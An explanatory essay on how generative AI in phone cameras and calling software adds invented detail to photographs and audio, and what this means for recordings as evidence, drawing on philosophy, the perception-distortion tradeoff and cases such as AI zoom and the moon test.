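# Recordings as evidence when AI processes what cameras and microphones capture

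## What gives a recording its standing as evidence

People give photographs, video and sound recordings more weight as evidence than drawings or verbal reports of the same events, and they tend to believe recordings unless they have reason to doubt them. This greater weight and tendency to believe make up the evidential privilege of recordings. A recording is a picture, video or sound file that a device makes by registering light or sound from a scene, meaning the particular things and events in front of the camera or microphone at the moment of capture. Philosophers were arguing about the basis of the evidential privilege long before smartphones. The argument now has practical importance because cameras, phones and calling software pass what they capture through learned models, which can add detail that the sensor never registered.

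A resident might photograph a distant car with a phone at high zoom, get a picture in which the licence plate is easy to read, and later give it to the police as proof of where the car was that evening. According to Google's page on the Pixel 11 Pro, *How Pixel’s AI Zoom Delivers Clear Photos From Far Away*, zoom beyond 30x combines several frames and uses generative AI to rebuild the distant image with new pixels. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026) shows how this general kind of processing can go wrong. In one example, an AI upscaling model turned the characters "GQB" on a licence plate into "608". The researchers, from Samsung and the University of Toronto, picked that example by hand and ran their experiments on a desktop processor, so it shows that the error can happen but not how often phones make it. They worry that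 such a picture could become evidence against the owner of another car whose plate matches the wrong number.

Police already use plate photographs this way. Greenwood (2026), in *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law*, describes how an officer stopped Grace Knowles, a Virginia woman, on a road trip through several states. By her account, the officer told her that a scan of her plate had revealed "suspicious travel patterns", and showed her software that mapped where cameras had recorded her car, with photographs of the plate. Because a plate number is used to identify a person through their car, one wrong character can lead police to somebody else, though nothing in her account suggests that those cameras invented any characters.

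### What the privilege contains

People find the resident's photograph persuasive for several reasons, which they usually don't distinguish. One is habit. Cavedon-Taylor, in *Deepfakes*, a survey of the philosophical literature, describes belief in photographs as spontaneous. Viewers believe what they see by default and hold back only if they have a positive reason to, such as knowing that the publisher prints falsehoods. Such a reason is called a defeater because it removes or weakens the justification for a belief. A defeater for the plate photograph might be a parking receipt that puts the car in another town, or the discovery that the phone's zoom redraws small characters. The receipt is evidence that the conclusion drawn from the photograph is false, while the discovery about the zoom only takes away the reason for believing it.

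Pictures can also make people believe claims that the pictures do nothing to prove. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* describes an experiment by Newman and colleagues in which participants judged trivia statements true more often when a picture of the subject came with them. One statement was that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches, and a picture of a macadamia nut is no evidence of that. The experiment compared pictures with no pictures, not photographs with drawings, so it only indirectly supports a special status for recordings. People may well believe other forms of communication by default too. In an NBC News report excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Is Intensifying a 'Collapse' of Trust Online, Experts Say*, Jeff Hancock, founder of the Stanford Social Media Lab, speaks of a "trust default" for communication in general. If people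 also believe speakers by default, default belief alone cannot explain why a photograph should outrank a witness.

*The Ontology of the Photographic Image*, by the French film critic André Bazin (2004), first appeared in 1945 and is the best-known early account of what the extra ingredient might be. Bazin wrote that photography's objective nature gives it "a quality of credibility absent from all other picture-making", because the image forms automatically and the photographer's personality enters only through the choice of object and the purpose in mind. He conceded that a very faithful drawing may tell us more about its subject, but thought it would still lack the photograph's "irrational power" over our faith. He thought viewers had to accept that the thing in a photograph existed, even if the image was fuzzy, distorted or useless as a document. Existence is a much narrower matter than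 accuracy of detail, so the resident's photograph remains good evidence that a car stood in the street even if it is poor evidence of which car.

Recordings can also show things their makers did not notice at the time. In *The Pencil of Nature*, his 1844 book of photographs, William Henry Fox Talbot, one of the inventors of photography, recommended examining prints with a large lens. He wrote that the photographer often finds, perhaps long afterwards, things he "had no notion of at the time", such as inscriptions, dates, placards and sometimes a distant clock face with the hour of the view "unconsciously recorded" on it. Beside a picture of a china collection, he wondered what a judge and jury would make of the picture's "mute testimony" against a thief, but left the question to lawyers. Abell (2010) argues in *The Epistemic Value of Photographs* that photographs are better than other pictures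 both as evidence that a scene existed and as sources of information about its easily overlooked features.

The resident might have meant to photograph a fallen tree and found the car in the background a week later. The plate number is then impressive evidence, because neither the resident's memory nor the resident's wishes could have put it there, but no witness can correct it. Overlooked details also tend to be small, distant or badly lit, so the camera captures the least data about them and the software has the most to fill in. Unlike Talbot's lens, which enlarged marks that light had left on the paper, a generative zoom can add marks of its own, and Masud and colleagues say that the probability of such filled-in content rises with the zoom factor.

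A recording also has standing as evidence because it depends counterfactually on the scene, meaning that it would have been different if the scene had been different. The philosophers Cohen and Meskin explain this idea with a thermometer in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*. If a working thermometer reads 72°F, the room is much more likely to be at 72°F than if it reads anything else, and the reading would have been higher if the room had been warmer. The thermometer carries no information about a second room that happens to be at 72°F, because its reading would not change if only that room warmed up.

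A careful drawing can also depend on its subject. If the plate had been different, an honest witness with good eyesight would have drawn it differently. But the drawing depends on the plate only through what the witness believes, so a witness who mistakes a Q for an O will draw an O. A photograph's dependence on its subject is belief-independent, meaning that it holds whatever the photographer believes about the scene. In a passage that Cavedon-Taylor quotes, the philosopher Richard Moran concludes that a photograph keeps all its value as a document even if we learn that the photographer is not presenting it as a true record. A speaker's words, by contrast, count as a reason for belief only because the speaker asserts them.

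Generative processing interferes with this by filling in detail from a learned prior, meaning what a model has absorbed from training data about how scenes usually look or sound, where the captured data do not settle the matter. Detail that the model adds without support from the captured data is invented detail (engineers call it hallucination). When a zoom turns "GQB" into "608", nobody's opinion about the car has affected the image, so it is still free of human belief in the way Bazin wanted. But the image's dependence on the scene has failed in places, though not everywhere, since a red car would still have come out differently from a blue one.

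A character in a photograph can be correct and still fail as evidence in the same way. Suppose a handful of pixels fits a B and an 8 equally well, and the model always turns such pixels into a B. If the plate does carry a B, the photograph is correct, but the same pixels from an 8 would also have become a B. Like the thermometer's reading in the second room, the match is therefore not evidence of which character the plate carries.

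### How strongly a picture supports a claim

How strongly evidence supports a claim is usually measured by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence has no bearing on the claim. Multiplying the odds of the claim before the evidence by the ratio gives the odds afterwards.

As a made-up example, suppose that fifty cars of the right model and colour were equally likely to have been in the street, and one of them is the suspect's. The odds that it was the suspect's car start at 1 to 49. A sharp photograph through a good lens might show the suspect's registration number 99 times in 100 if that car was there, and once in 1,000 if it was one of the others. The likelihood ratio is then 990, which moves the odds to about 20 to 1 in favour. With heavy generative zoom, the suspect's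 number might appear 40 times in 100 if that car was there and 8 times in 100 if another was. That ratio is 5, which moves the odds to about 1 to 10, still well against. The same zoomed picture could have a very high ratio for the claim that some car of that colour was in the street. The likelihood ratio depends on both the picture and the claim, so no single figure can measure how good the picture is as evidence.

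The two photographs could look equally crisp, which is a fairly recent problem. *Hallucination Score* (2025) explains that non-generative upscaling models average over the possible sharp versions of an image, which produces a blur, whereas generative models can produce images that are sharp, detailed and completely wrong. Blur gives anyone looking at an image a visible reason to doubt its details. When software replaces blurred characters with clean ones, viewers lose that warning even though the reason for doubt remains.

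Forensic examiners try to record their uncertainty. Wang (2026), an employee of the vendor Third Engine, writes in the trade-press article *Beyond Blur* that some footage supports only part of a plate, or several candidate characters, and that forcing a complete reading may go beyond the source material. A phone that returns a single, complete plate number doesn't show the resident any of the alternatives.

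### Fabricated, edited, or partly generated

Recordings can mislead in different ways. Public discussion mostly concerns fabrication, where the scene never existed. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) cites a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that circulated as breaking news in 2023, and synthetic group portraits that linked the New York politician Zohran Mamdani to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A recording of a real scene can also be edited after capture. Poynter, the journalism institute, reported that in 2026 the White House shared a photograph of an arrested protester in Minneapolis after someone had added tears to her face and darkened her skin.

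The plate photograph belongs with neither, because a working camera recorded a real scene and no one meant to deceive, yet part of the picture came from a learned prior during capture. Similar processing can act on sound and video as they travel between devices. What follows is mainly about detail generated during capture and transmission, partly because it has had much less attention. Masud and colleagues observe that people debating altered images concentrate on what happens after capture and take the camera's own output as authentic. They trace the change in that output to the image signal processor, the hardware and software in a camera that turn sensor readings into a viewable picture, where manufacturers have begun to install AI modules.

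An investigator who suspects an edit can look for the earlier file, but with capture-time processing, the file that comes out of the camera is usually the earliest version anyone will have. One exception is Google's Pixel 10 Pro, which kept the unprocessed photograph beside the enhanced one, according to Android Authority's *The Pixel 10 Pro's 100x zoom is Google's most controversial use* (2025). Editing can also involve similar processing, since an analyst can put an old security-camera frame through much the same kind of model. The magazine Documentary gives the example of a person forty feet from the camera, whose face is only a few dozen pixels, and enhancement adds eyelashes and a sharper jawline that no camera captured. But unlike the resident with the phone, who only zoomed in, whoever enhanced that frame chose to do so and can be asked about it.

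Most of this invented detail is harmless. Masud and colleagues say it usually makes edges and textures crisper without changing the meaning of the picture. Text is more of a problem because, as Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TGSR*, a method for suppressing false text in upscaled images, errors in text are discrete and carry meaning. One wrong character on a number plate can point to a different car, while slightly wrong veins on a leaf don't change what the picture shows.

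Fabrication and capture-time invention also affect belief in opposite ways. Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) report in *Seeing Is Not Believing* that realistic AI videos disrupt viewers' confidence in authentic ones. An undisclosed AI zoom, by contrast, leaves viewers confident of a detail they have reason to doubt. Calls for more public scepticism don't address either problem very well, because viewers lack a way to tell what to doubt.

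### Four accounts, and where they part

In *Factive Pictorial Experience*, Hopkins states the common view that photographs can serve as evidence in newspapers and courts in a way that other pictures cannot. He is writing about traditional film photography. Whether the claim also holds for phone photographs depends on what made it true of film.

Philosophers have given four main accounts of why recordings count as evidence. Kendall Walton's transparency thesis is that we literally see things through photographs of them, much as we see them through a telescope. Cohen and Meskin reply that photographs are special because they carry information about how things look, even to a viewer who doesn't know where those things are, and because viewers recognise them as the kind of picture that does so. *Photographically based knowledge* (Cavedon-Taylor, 2013) holds that photographs give perceptual knowledge,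 whereas handmade pictures amount to testimony. This independence from testimony lets recordings serve as what Regina Rini calls an "epistemic backstop", a check on what people say. The fourth account is that social practice, meaning habits, professions and penalties, has done more than anything inside the device to make it reasonable to rely on recordings.

All four lead to the same conclusion about a snapshot in good light, which is one reason it has been hard to choose between them, but they lead to different conclusions about the zoomed plate.

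A photograph's special standing as evidence depends largely on whether people can tell recorded detail from invented detail. If they can, an account that bases this standing on seeing or on information can still apply to the recorded part of the picture, though not to the rest. If they cannot, the standing of the recorded part is in doubt too. Cohen and Meskin, in *Photography and Its Epistemic Values*, compare obvious truth-tellers with a group of informants in which some are reliable but nobody can tell which. Even a reliable member of that group is not much use, because the listener has no reason to take the report as evidence. A photograph with unmarked invented detail is in a similar position. When Masud and colleagues upscaled a photograph of distant text, "mail" became "mall". A second photograph, taken from closer up, showed the true word, but they add that no such reference would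 be available in practice.

A viewer who cannot tell whether a recording is reliable may still be able to rely on a court, newsroom or laboratory that can. Whether these institutions can make that judgment well is partly an empirical question, but accounts of why recordings count as evidence also disagree about what their success would mean. If recordings have always owed their standing to social practice, new rules for handling AI-processed recordings would continue the old arrangement, whereas if that standing came from the device, the rules would be a substitute for something lost.

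Recordings are even harder to rely on when overseeing AI systems. People check what these systems have done by looking at recordings, such as footage of a robot at work or captures of an agent's screen, and both the system and the equipment recording it may contain a learned model. Someone reviewing the screen captures of an agent that worked overnight may also have no other witness to consult, whereas a traffic court can call the neighbours.

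## How a phone camera turns light into a picture, and where it invents detail

Digital cameras inferred parts of their pictures long before they used generative models. A sensor produces a grid of brightness readings, which the image signal processor (ISP) turns into a picture in a series of steps. Masud and colleagues list noise removal, demosaicing, white balance, colour and tone adjustment, sharpening and digital zoom. Manufacturers order and combine these steps differently, but for each one we can ask which values came from the light and which from an assumption about what scenes are like. Nearly every digital photograph contains inferred values, so inference alone can't be what is wrong with a generative zoom. What the software infers from and what its mistakes look like matter more.

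### From photons to a file

Each pixel on the sensor collects light during the exposure and turns it into an electrical charge. Light arrives as separate photons at random moments, so two exposures of the same wall give slightly different readings. A pixel that collects N photons on average typically varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. In bright sun, a pixel might collect 10,000 photons, give or take 100, an error of 1%. On a number plate at dusk, it might collect 25, give or take 5, an error of 20%, and the electronics add more noise. These readings are all the camera measures. Software can improve on them in only two ways, by using more readings or by assuming something about the scene.

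The pixels can't tell colours apart, so manufacturers cover the sensor with a mosaic of filters. In the usual Bayer pattern, half the pixels receive green light, a quarter red and a quarter blue. Each pixel therefore measures one of the three colour values it needs in the finished picture. Software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing, so two thirds of the colour values in a conventional full-resolution photograph are estimates. Demosaicing works because colours mostly change gradually and edges in red, green and blue tend to fall in the same places. It fails on very fine patterns, which is why a striped shirt can come out with coloured bands that the cloth doesn't have.

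Phones often give up resolution to get better readings. PetaPixel's *Google Pixel 11 Pro Review* (2026) lists the main camera as a 50-megapixel Quad Bayer sensor, a design in which blocks of four neighbouring pixels share a colour. Pixel phones combine neighbouring pixels by default and save pictures of about 12 megapixels, according to Simons (2026), in *Thinking of buying the base Pixel 11?*

Software that removes noise from a single frame has only one reading for each pixel, so it averages pixels that look alike, on the assumption that they show the same surface. This can erase a faint scratch or a thin wire.

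Merging a burst of frames reduces noise by collecting more light. Hasinoff and colleagues at Google described the method behind the company's HDR+ mode in *Burst photography for high dynamic range and low-light imaging on mobile cameras* (2016). The phone takes several short, dark exposures, chooses a sharp one as the reference, aligns the others with it tile by tile, and averages them. Averaging eight frames cuts random noise to roughly a third of the level in a single frame. When a tile doesn't match because something moved, the software relies more on the reference frame, so a passing car comes out noisier instead of leaving a faint double image.

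In *Handheld Multi-Frame Super-Resolution* (2019), Wronski and colleagues, also at Google, used the shake of the photographer's hand to gain resolution. The shake moves the sensor by fractions of a pixel between frames, so a point in the scene that fell under a green filter in one frame may fall under a red one in the next. The software can then use actual readings for much of the colour that demosaicing would have had to estimate, and readings that fall between the original grid positions add finer detail. Google still describes the Pixel 11 Pro's zoom up to 30x in these terms. More frames can't remove the limits of the lens. If the lens has blurred two strokes of a letter into one, every frame contains the same blur, and merging the frames reduces noise without separating the strokes.

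White balance and tone mapping change values across the picture without adding anything to it. For white balance, the software estimates the colour of the light and rescales red, green and blue to compensate, so a wrong estimate can make a white car under a street lamp look yellow. Tone mapping compresses the range of brightness in a scene into the narrower range a screen can show, usually by brightening the shadows. A street that was nearly black can come out well lit, which makes it hard to prove from a night photograph how visible a pedestrian was to a driver. Sharpening then raises the contrast along edges and can leave bright or dark outlines around them.

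Ordinary digital zoom crops the picture and enlarges what remains. The extra pixels are weighted averages of their neighbours, so they add no detail. Finally, compression makes the file smaller by discarding fine variation that people hardly notice, and in JPEG files it can leave visible blocks. Compression theorists used to balance only file size against accuracy. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes a third requirement they now add, that the decompressed pictures should have the statistics of natural images. A decoder that meets this requirement at a very small file size has to supply texture that the file doesn't contain.

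The conventional versions of these steps all make mistakes, but mostly by losing, smearing or recolouring detail. They use general assumptions about edges and smooth surfaces, and have no stored letter shapes or faces to fill in what the lens failed to resolve.

### Why some models commit to a guess

A learned model in the ISP does not have to invent anything. Masud and colleagues describe designs in which engineers train the early stages, such as noise removal, only to reproduce the true signal. The engineers use training that favours attractive results towards the end of the pipeline, for upscaling and low-light enhancement, where Masud and colleagues expect most of the false content to arise.

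Upscaling has to fill in detail that the input lacks. Enlarging a picture four times in each direction means producing sixteen pixels for every one in the input, and a huge number of different sharp scenes could have produced the same blurred input. To train a model for this, engineers typically take sharp photographs, degrade them, run the model on the degraded versions and score its output against the originals. The scoring method determines what the model produces when several scenes fit the input.

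Suppose a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). The output with the lowest average squared error is grey (0.5), which is always off by 0.5 and so has a squared error of 0.25. A model that chose black or white at random would be right half the time and off by 1 the other half, for an average squared error of 0.5. Training on squared error therefore favours grey, and a picture with many pixels averaged in this way looks blurred.

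Other training methods penalise the grey fuzz that comes from averaging. A perceptual objective compares the output with the original using features that an image-recognition network extracts, so texture counts as well as individual pixel values. Adversarial training adds a second network that learns to distinguish the model's output from real photographs, and the model scores better when the second network classifies its output as real. Diffusion models learn to remove artificial noise from images step by step. An image generator starts from pure noise, but Android Authority explains that an upscaler can start from the noisy crop the camera captured. Real photographs contain hardly any grey fuzz, so all three methods push a model towards one sharp version of the scene, even where the data would fit many.

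Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that better training can't make this conflict disappear. They distinguish two things that people run together when they call a restored picture good. Distortion measures how far the restored picture is from the original. Perceptual quality measures how much the restored pictures look like natural ones, whether or not they resemble the originals. Write X for the original image, Y for the degraded version that the camera has, R for the algorithm that restores it, and X̂ for the restoration. The best perceptual quality available at a given level of distortion D is then

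$$P(D) = \min_{R} \left\{\, d(p_X, p_{\hat{X}}) \;:\; \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X, \hat{X})] \le D \,\right\}$$

Here Δ is any measure of the difference between two images, and the constraint keeps its average at or below D. The function d measures how far the statistics of restored images are from those of natural ones, and is 0 when the two are identical. The minimum is over every possible R, so P(D) is a limit on all algorithms, including future ones.

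Blau and Michaeli showed that P(D) never rises as D grows, and that for the usual choices of d the curve is convex. An algorithm on the curve can become more realistic only by becoming less accurate, and vice versa. The tradeoff is worst at the extremes, so an algorithm whose output already looks nearly natural must give up a lot of accuracy for a little more realism. The tradeoff exists for every measure of distortion, though it tends to be milder for measures that compare the content of images than for those that compare pixels.

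They also show that, with squared error, perfect realism never requires more than twice the lowest achievable distortion. An algorithm that picks at random among the possible originals, in proportion to their probability, has exactly twice that distortion. For the black-or-white pixel, picking at random gives a distortion of 0.5, and the lowest achievable is 0.25. A related result in *Looks Too Good To Be True* (2024) is that perfect perceptual quality requires at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the restoration problem.

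A factor of two is probably tolerable for holiday pictures. But it is an average over pixels and images, and a wrong character on a number plate changes too few pixels to affect it much.

The theorem also explains why realism is a poor guide to accuracy. Blau and Michaeli define perceptual quality through a test in which an ideal judge sees an image and decides whether it is natural or came from the algorithm. At perfect quality, the judge does no better than chance. An algorithm could pass this test by ignoring the camera's data and returning random natural photographs. No real zoom does that, but a viewer can't tell from an image's realism alone how much of the camera's data went into it.

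Always choosing the single most probable original doesn't solve the problem either. Blau and Michaeli tried this on noisy pictures of handwritten digits, from a set in which about one picture in eleven was blank. As they raised the noise, the method returned more blanks, erasing digits that had been there. A photograph often matters as evidence because it shows something unusual, and a method that always restores the most likely scene will tend to remove it.

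The trade-off between sharpness and accuracy exists only where the data leave the original unsettled, so a sharp picture isn't necessarily partly false. In Blau and Michaeli's worked example, the trade-off became more severe as the noise increased. A bigger lens, more light or more frames can therefore make a picture both sharper and more accurate. Manufacturers can also choose how much accuracy to give up for sharpness. In another experiment on the digits, Blau and Michaeli increased the weight of the adversarial part of the training, and the results changed gradually from blurry and accurate to sharp and inaccurate. A camera maker that sets this weight high has chosen for the buyer to risk wrong detail rather than leave detail visibly missing.

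### What invented detail looks like

Masud and colleagues built one of their data sets by running two versions of RealESRGAN, a public upscaling network, on the same photographs. The network's developers had released one version trained on reconstruction alone and another with further adversarial training, so comparing them isolates the effect of the training objective. The researchers treated the differences between the outputs as invented content. In one portrait, the adversarial version turned a brown eye green. In other pictures, the strap of a bag disappeared and crops in an aerial view changed their appearance.

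The same work includes the altered number plate, the "mail" that became "mall", and a second plate on which R and M became A and N, and an 8 looked like a B. In another example, upscaling changed the direction of a person's gaze and the shape of the mouth and teeth. The face is still in the right place, with roughly the right expression, but someone trying to identify a stranger would be relying on the features that had changed.

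Low-light enhancement can destroy information as well as add it. Masud and colleagues show a dim photograph of a QR code that opens a web address when scanned. The enhanced version is brighter and more attractive, but the code no longer scans because the ISP-style processing lost information the camera had captured. They also found that low-light enhancement changed an "i" into an "l" without any zoom.

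These examples all come from public research models, because outsiders can rarely access the intermediate images inside a phone. Masud and colleagues propose saving a small data file with each photograph so that software could recover the earlier version.

In *Evaluating and Preserving High-level Fidelity in Super-Resolution*, Rocafort, Su and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice such changes. They showed each of 723 outputs from five upscaling models beside its original to at least twelve people and asked whether the meaning of the content had changed. Some failures went well beyond lettering. One model turned a cloud into part of a bird's wing, and another output replaced a man on a quad bike with a parakeet. Answers tended to be nearly unanimous either way, so people who can see the original largely agree on whether a model has altered its meaning. The results don't show how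 often models make such changes, because the researchers chose the images to cover all levels of similarity evenly.

SeeSR, the model with a reputation for the best-looking output, did not preserve content well. Rocafort and colleagues blame a component that captions the blurred input and uses the caption to guide the restoration, so a wrong caption produces a wrong picture. StableSR, an older diffusion model with less impressive image quality, kept most of the original information. Generative upscalers can evidently differ a good deal in how much they invent. Automatic quality scores that don't use the original were almost useless for finding the changes, and their rank correlations with the human verdicts were between 0.04 and 0.29. One measure that compares the output with the original reached 0.81, but the resident who photographed the car has no sharp original for comparison.

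Engineers' standards can also be looser than evidence requires. *Hallucination Score* counts a departure from the true image as a hallucination to the extent that a viewer would recognise it as anomalous, so new texture that nobody would notice counts as harmless. That makes sense for a company that doesn't want to annoy its customers, but in court a plausible wrong digit is more dangerous than an obviously mangled one. Even by this standard, the researchers, some of them from Samsung, concluded in July 2025 that the generative upscalers of the time could not be trusted for phone zoom. Google announced a phone zoom that used generative upscaling the following month.

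### The moon test

The best-known demonstration on a phone that people could buy came two years earlier, in March 2023. A Reddit user posting as ibreakphotos shrank a high-resolution picture of the moon to 170 by 170 pixels and blurred it until the surface detail was gone. The user displayed the result on a monitor, turned off the lights, and photographed the screen from across the room with a Samsung Galaxy S23 Ultra. The phone's picture showed craters that were not visible on the monitor.

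Follow-up tests largely ruled out the possibility that the phone was only sharpening the blurred picture. Blurring spreads detail out without always erasing it, so clever sharpening might have recovered some craters. In one test, the user turned the brightest areas of the picture a uniform white, leaving no detail there to recover, and the phone still added texture. In another, the picture contained two blurred moons side by side. The phone added detail to only one, although a general sharpening method would have treated them alike. In a further test, the user put one plain grey square on the moon's disc and another on the black sky beside it. The phone added something like lunar texture to the square on the moon and left the other grey.

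Samsung replied within days that its Scene Optimizer feature recognises the moon at zoom levels of 25x and above, combines more than ten frames, and then applies a deep-learning model to remove noise and enhance detail. Users could turn the feature off. Samsung denied that the phone laid another image over the photograph, and said it would work to reduce confusion between photographing the real moon and photographing a picture of it.

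The denial and the test results can both be true, because a network trained on many moon photographs can reproduce lunar texture without keeping a picture of the moon to paste in. Whether the phone stores the craters as an image or in a network's weights makes little difference to a viewer who wants to know where they came from.

The moon always turns nearly the same face towards the Earth, so craters that a model adds from its training will usually be in about the right place. The photograph can therefore be accurate without containing any information about the moon's surface that night. Adding a grey square is a useful test because it makes the scene differ from what the model has learned. Number plates always differ in this way, because a model may have learned how plates look in general but can't have learned which one is on a particular car.

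### Phones with generative features in 2025 and 2026

Google's Pixel 10 Pro, from August 2025, took this kind of processing beyond a single familiar object. It extended the zoom to 100x using a diffusion model, which Google's *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10* describes as the first in the Pixel's camera. According to Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action*, the model uses the few details available, such as shapes and colours, and fills in the missing information, including details that the sensor "couldn't physically capture on its own". The model runs on the phone within seconds. Google first called the feature Pro Res Zoom and dropped "Res" in March 2026 without changing how it works, according to TechRepublic's *Google Simplifies Pixel 10 Pro's 100x Zoom Branding With New Name* (2026).

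The owner doesn't have to ask for generative processing each time. Google's *Take high-quality photos on your Pixel phone or tablet* explains that once the model is on the phone, where it may come already installed, every press of the shutter above 30x produces two pictures, one with generative enhancement and one with enhancement that doesn't use generative AI. The second picture has still been through an ISP's merging and sharpening, so Google's description is more exact than that of Android Authority, which called it the unprocessed original. It is still much better evidence than the first picture, and an investigator who receives only the generative version should ask for the other.

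On the Pixel 11 Pro and Pro XL, released in August 2026, generative zoom works from 30x to 120x. According to Simons, the base Pixel 11 lacks this feature and stops at 30x ordinary digital zoom. Simons calls the output of the earlier 100x version "an effectively generated picture based on a real scene". PetaPixel shows a dog before and after processing on the new phone, and *The Pixel 11 Pro's 120x zoom is ridiculous* (Bhutani, 2026) shows a non-generative zoom of Delhi's Qutub Minar beside the generated one, so it is still possible to get a picture without the invented detail.

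Google's Pixel 10 Pro switches off the diffusion processing when it detects a person as the subject, according to Android Authority, and PetaPixel found that the Pixel 11 Pro's version won't modify people either. Android Authority illustrated the reason by running a different diffusion upscaler eight times on one low-resolution face, with identical settings, and got eight slightly different people. The face was computer-generated and the test was informal, but it shows how much of a single convincing portrait may be chance. The exclusion also depends on the phone recognising a person in the picture, which may be hard when the figure is only a few pixels tall.

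Text gets no comparable protection. PetaPixel reports that the Pixel 11 Pro replaces writing with nonsense shapes when the source is too small or unclear. Bhutani used the phone's zoom for a week and got readable lettering from a distant building in good light. In the same scene, the phone added a faint pattern to the window panes that wasn't there when Bhutani looked at them up close. The phone also turned the writing on a small can in a dim room into gibberish, and did the same to a distant road sign in poor light.

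Gibberish is less worrying in one respect, because nobody will mistake it for a registration number. A picture is probably most likely to mislead when it has enough data for the model to produce well-formed characters but not enough to determine which ones. Neither review tested number plates, but Google's demonstration photographs for the Pixel 10 Pro include a distant truck, so Google expects people to zoom in on vehicles.

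Owners of these phones don't always know what the zoom does. Kellen (2026) reports in *Pixel 11 Pro Owners Are Roasting Its AI Pro Zoom Feature* that after a partial lunar eclipse in August 2026, many new owners posted crisp pictures of it online to show how good the camera was. They were apparently unaware that generative AI had rebuilt the pictures, and other users mocked them. One person posted both the original and the AI-rebuilt version from a Pixel 10 Pro, which made the difference plain. These owners had taken the pictures themselves and could have learned about the feature. A police officer or juror who sees such a picture later will usually know less about it.

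Android Authority reported in 2025 that the OnePlus 13 and the OPPO Find X8 series also fill in missing detail at extreme distances, using OPPO's AI Telescope Zoom. It warned that, unlike Google, other manufacturers may not exclude faces from this processing.

There is weaker evidence that phones on sale invent detail in low light. Masud and colleagues show what generative enhancement can do to a dark picture, but Google's established Night Sight mode combines frames, and Android Authority describes it as inventing nothing. The Pixel 11 Pro adds an "Instant" version that Google says is up to 4.5 times faster. Simons describes the improvement as speed, which doesn't show that the phone generates any detail. A night photograph from a recent phone may be a poor guide to how dark the street was, even if a model made up nothing in it.

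Group-shot features can cause a different problem by combining several real moments into one that never happened. Best Take, an editing tool on the Pixel 8 and later, lets the user choose each person's expression from a series of similar photographs. On the Pixel 10, Google says, a single tap may capture a burst, and Google Photos may then automatically merge everyone's best expressions into a new image if the user has turned on two settings. Magic Capture, on the Pixel 11, mostly avoids the problem by choosing among existing frames. Google says it analyses almost 400 frames in a typical session and applies edits such as unblurring only if the user opts in.

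Add Me, on the Pixel 9 and later, goes further than Best Take. The photographer takes a picture of the group, then hands the phone to someone in it and steps into the frame for a second picture. The camera stitches the two together. Everyone in the result stood in front of the lens, so the picture is good evidence that they were all there, but not that the photographer and the person who took over the phone stood side by side.

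## Sound, video calls, scans and transcripts

Calling software processes the sound of an online call before a recorder receives it, so the person recording usually has no other version to check, unlike a Pixel owner, who can open a non-generative version of a zoomed photograph. Calls also need repairs that photographs don't, because some of the sound can be lost in transmission, and a few of those repairs make up sound.

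### Speech on calls

The most common repair is noise removal. Engineers mix clean speech with recorded noise and train a network to recover the speech. A simple suppressor estimates how much of each frequency is speech at each moment and turns down the rest. By June 2022 Microsoft had made learned noise suppression the default in Teams on Windows, Mac and iOS, according to Golestaneh's *Expanding background noise suppression across platforms and scenarios* (2022). Microsoft's *Ensuring Enhanced Noise Suppression and other advanced features work as expected* (2024) describes it as the default for all users. In 2025 Microsoft began extending it to people who dial in by phone.

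Noise suppression may weaken a recording as evidence even if it adds nothing, because it removes sounds. A commenter under Golestaneh's post reported running a washing machine during calls without anyone hearing it, so a quiet background on a Teams recording is poor evidence that the room was quiet. The software might also remove a siren or a barking dog that could have shown where the caller was.

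Generative noise-removal systems instead synthesise new speech, using the noisy version as a guide. *Reducing Linguistic Hallucination in LM-Based Speech Enhancement via Noise-Invariant Acoustic-Semantic Distillation* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds on 913 short recordings of people reading aloud, with added noise that was sometimes louder than the voice. A speech recogniser got 12.0% of the words wrong on the noisy recordings, 10.0% after a non-generative system, BSRNN, had cleaned them, and 33.6% after a generative one, UniSE. Yet UniSE's output scored higher on an automatic measure of sound quality (3.40) than the original recordings without added noise (3.08).

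The researchers reduced the errors to 7.1% by training their own generative system to match the content of clean speech as well as its sound. The recogniser missed 2.1% of words even in clean speech, so these figures are better for ranking systems than for predicting what a juror would mishear. All of these are research systems, and Golestaneh doesn't specify whether the Teams suppressor generates speech or only reduces noise.

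Everyday calling software invents sound when part of a call goes missing. Calls travel in packets that typically hold 20 milliseconds of sound. When a packet fails to arrive, the receiving software fills the gap by extrapolating from the sound before it. In 2022 Microsoft announced a neural network for Teams that predicts up to 80 milliseconds, compared with 20 or 40 for older methods, and makes common losses "undetectable to Teams users". It runs automatically, but only when the connection is poor. Eighty milliseconds is shorter than most syllables, but it can hold the "t" that separates "can't pay" from "can pay". A listener who hears a gap can ask the speaker to repeat the word, but has no reason to ask if the software has filled the gap smoothly.

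Version 1.5 of Opus, an open-source format for compressing sound, includes a machine-learning model that fills gaps in the audio, but it is off by default. The engineers behind Opus acknowledge that generative models could fill long gaps with "very plausible words", but they decided against this because they want listeners to hear the words the speaker said. Instead, they put a highly compressed copy of up to a second of speech into every packet, so each 20-millisecond stretch effectively goes out fifty times. The receiver still synthesises the missing speech, but from data about what the speaker said, so different words would have produced different audio.

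Compression can alter speech even when every packet arrives. In a neural speech codec, one network turns speech into a short series of code numbers and another regenerates the voice from them. In *From Hallucination to Articulation*, Yi and Kim (2026) built one that uses 187.5 bits per second, compared with 64,000 for a traditional digital phone line. With so few codes available, two different speech sounds can share one. The decoder may then produce a clear but wrong consonant or vowel, where a non-generative decoder would have produced noise.

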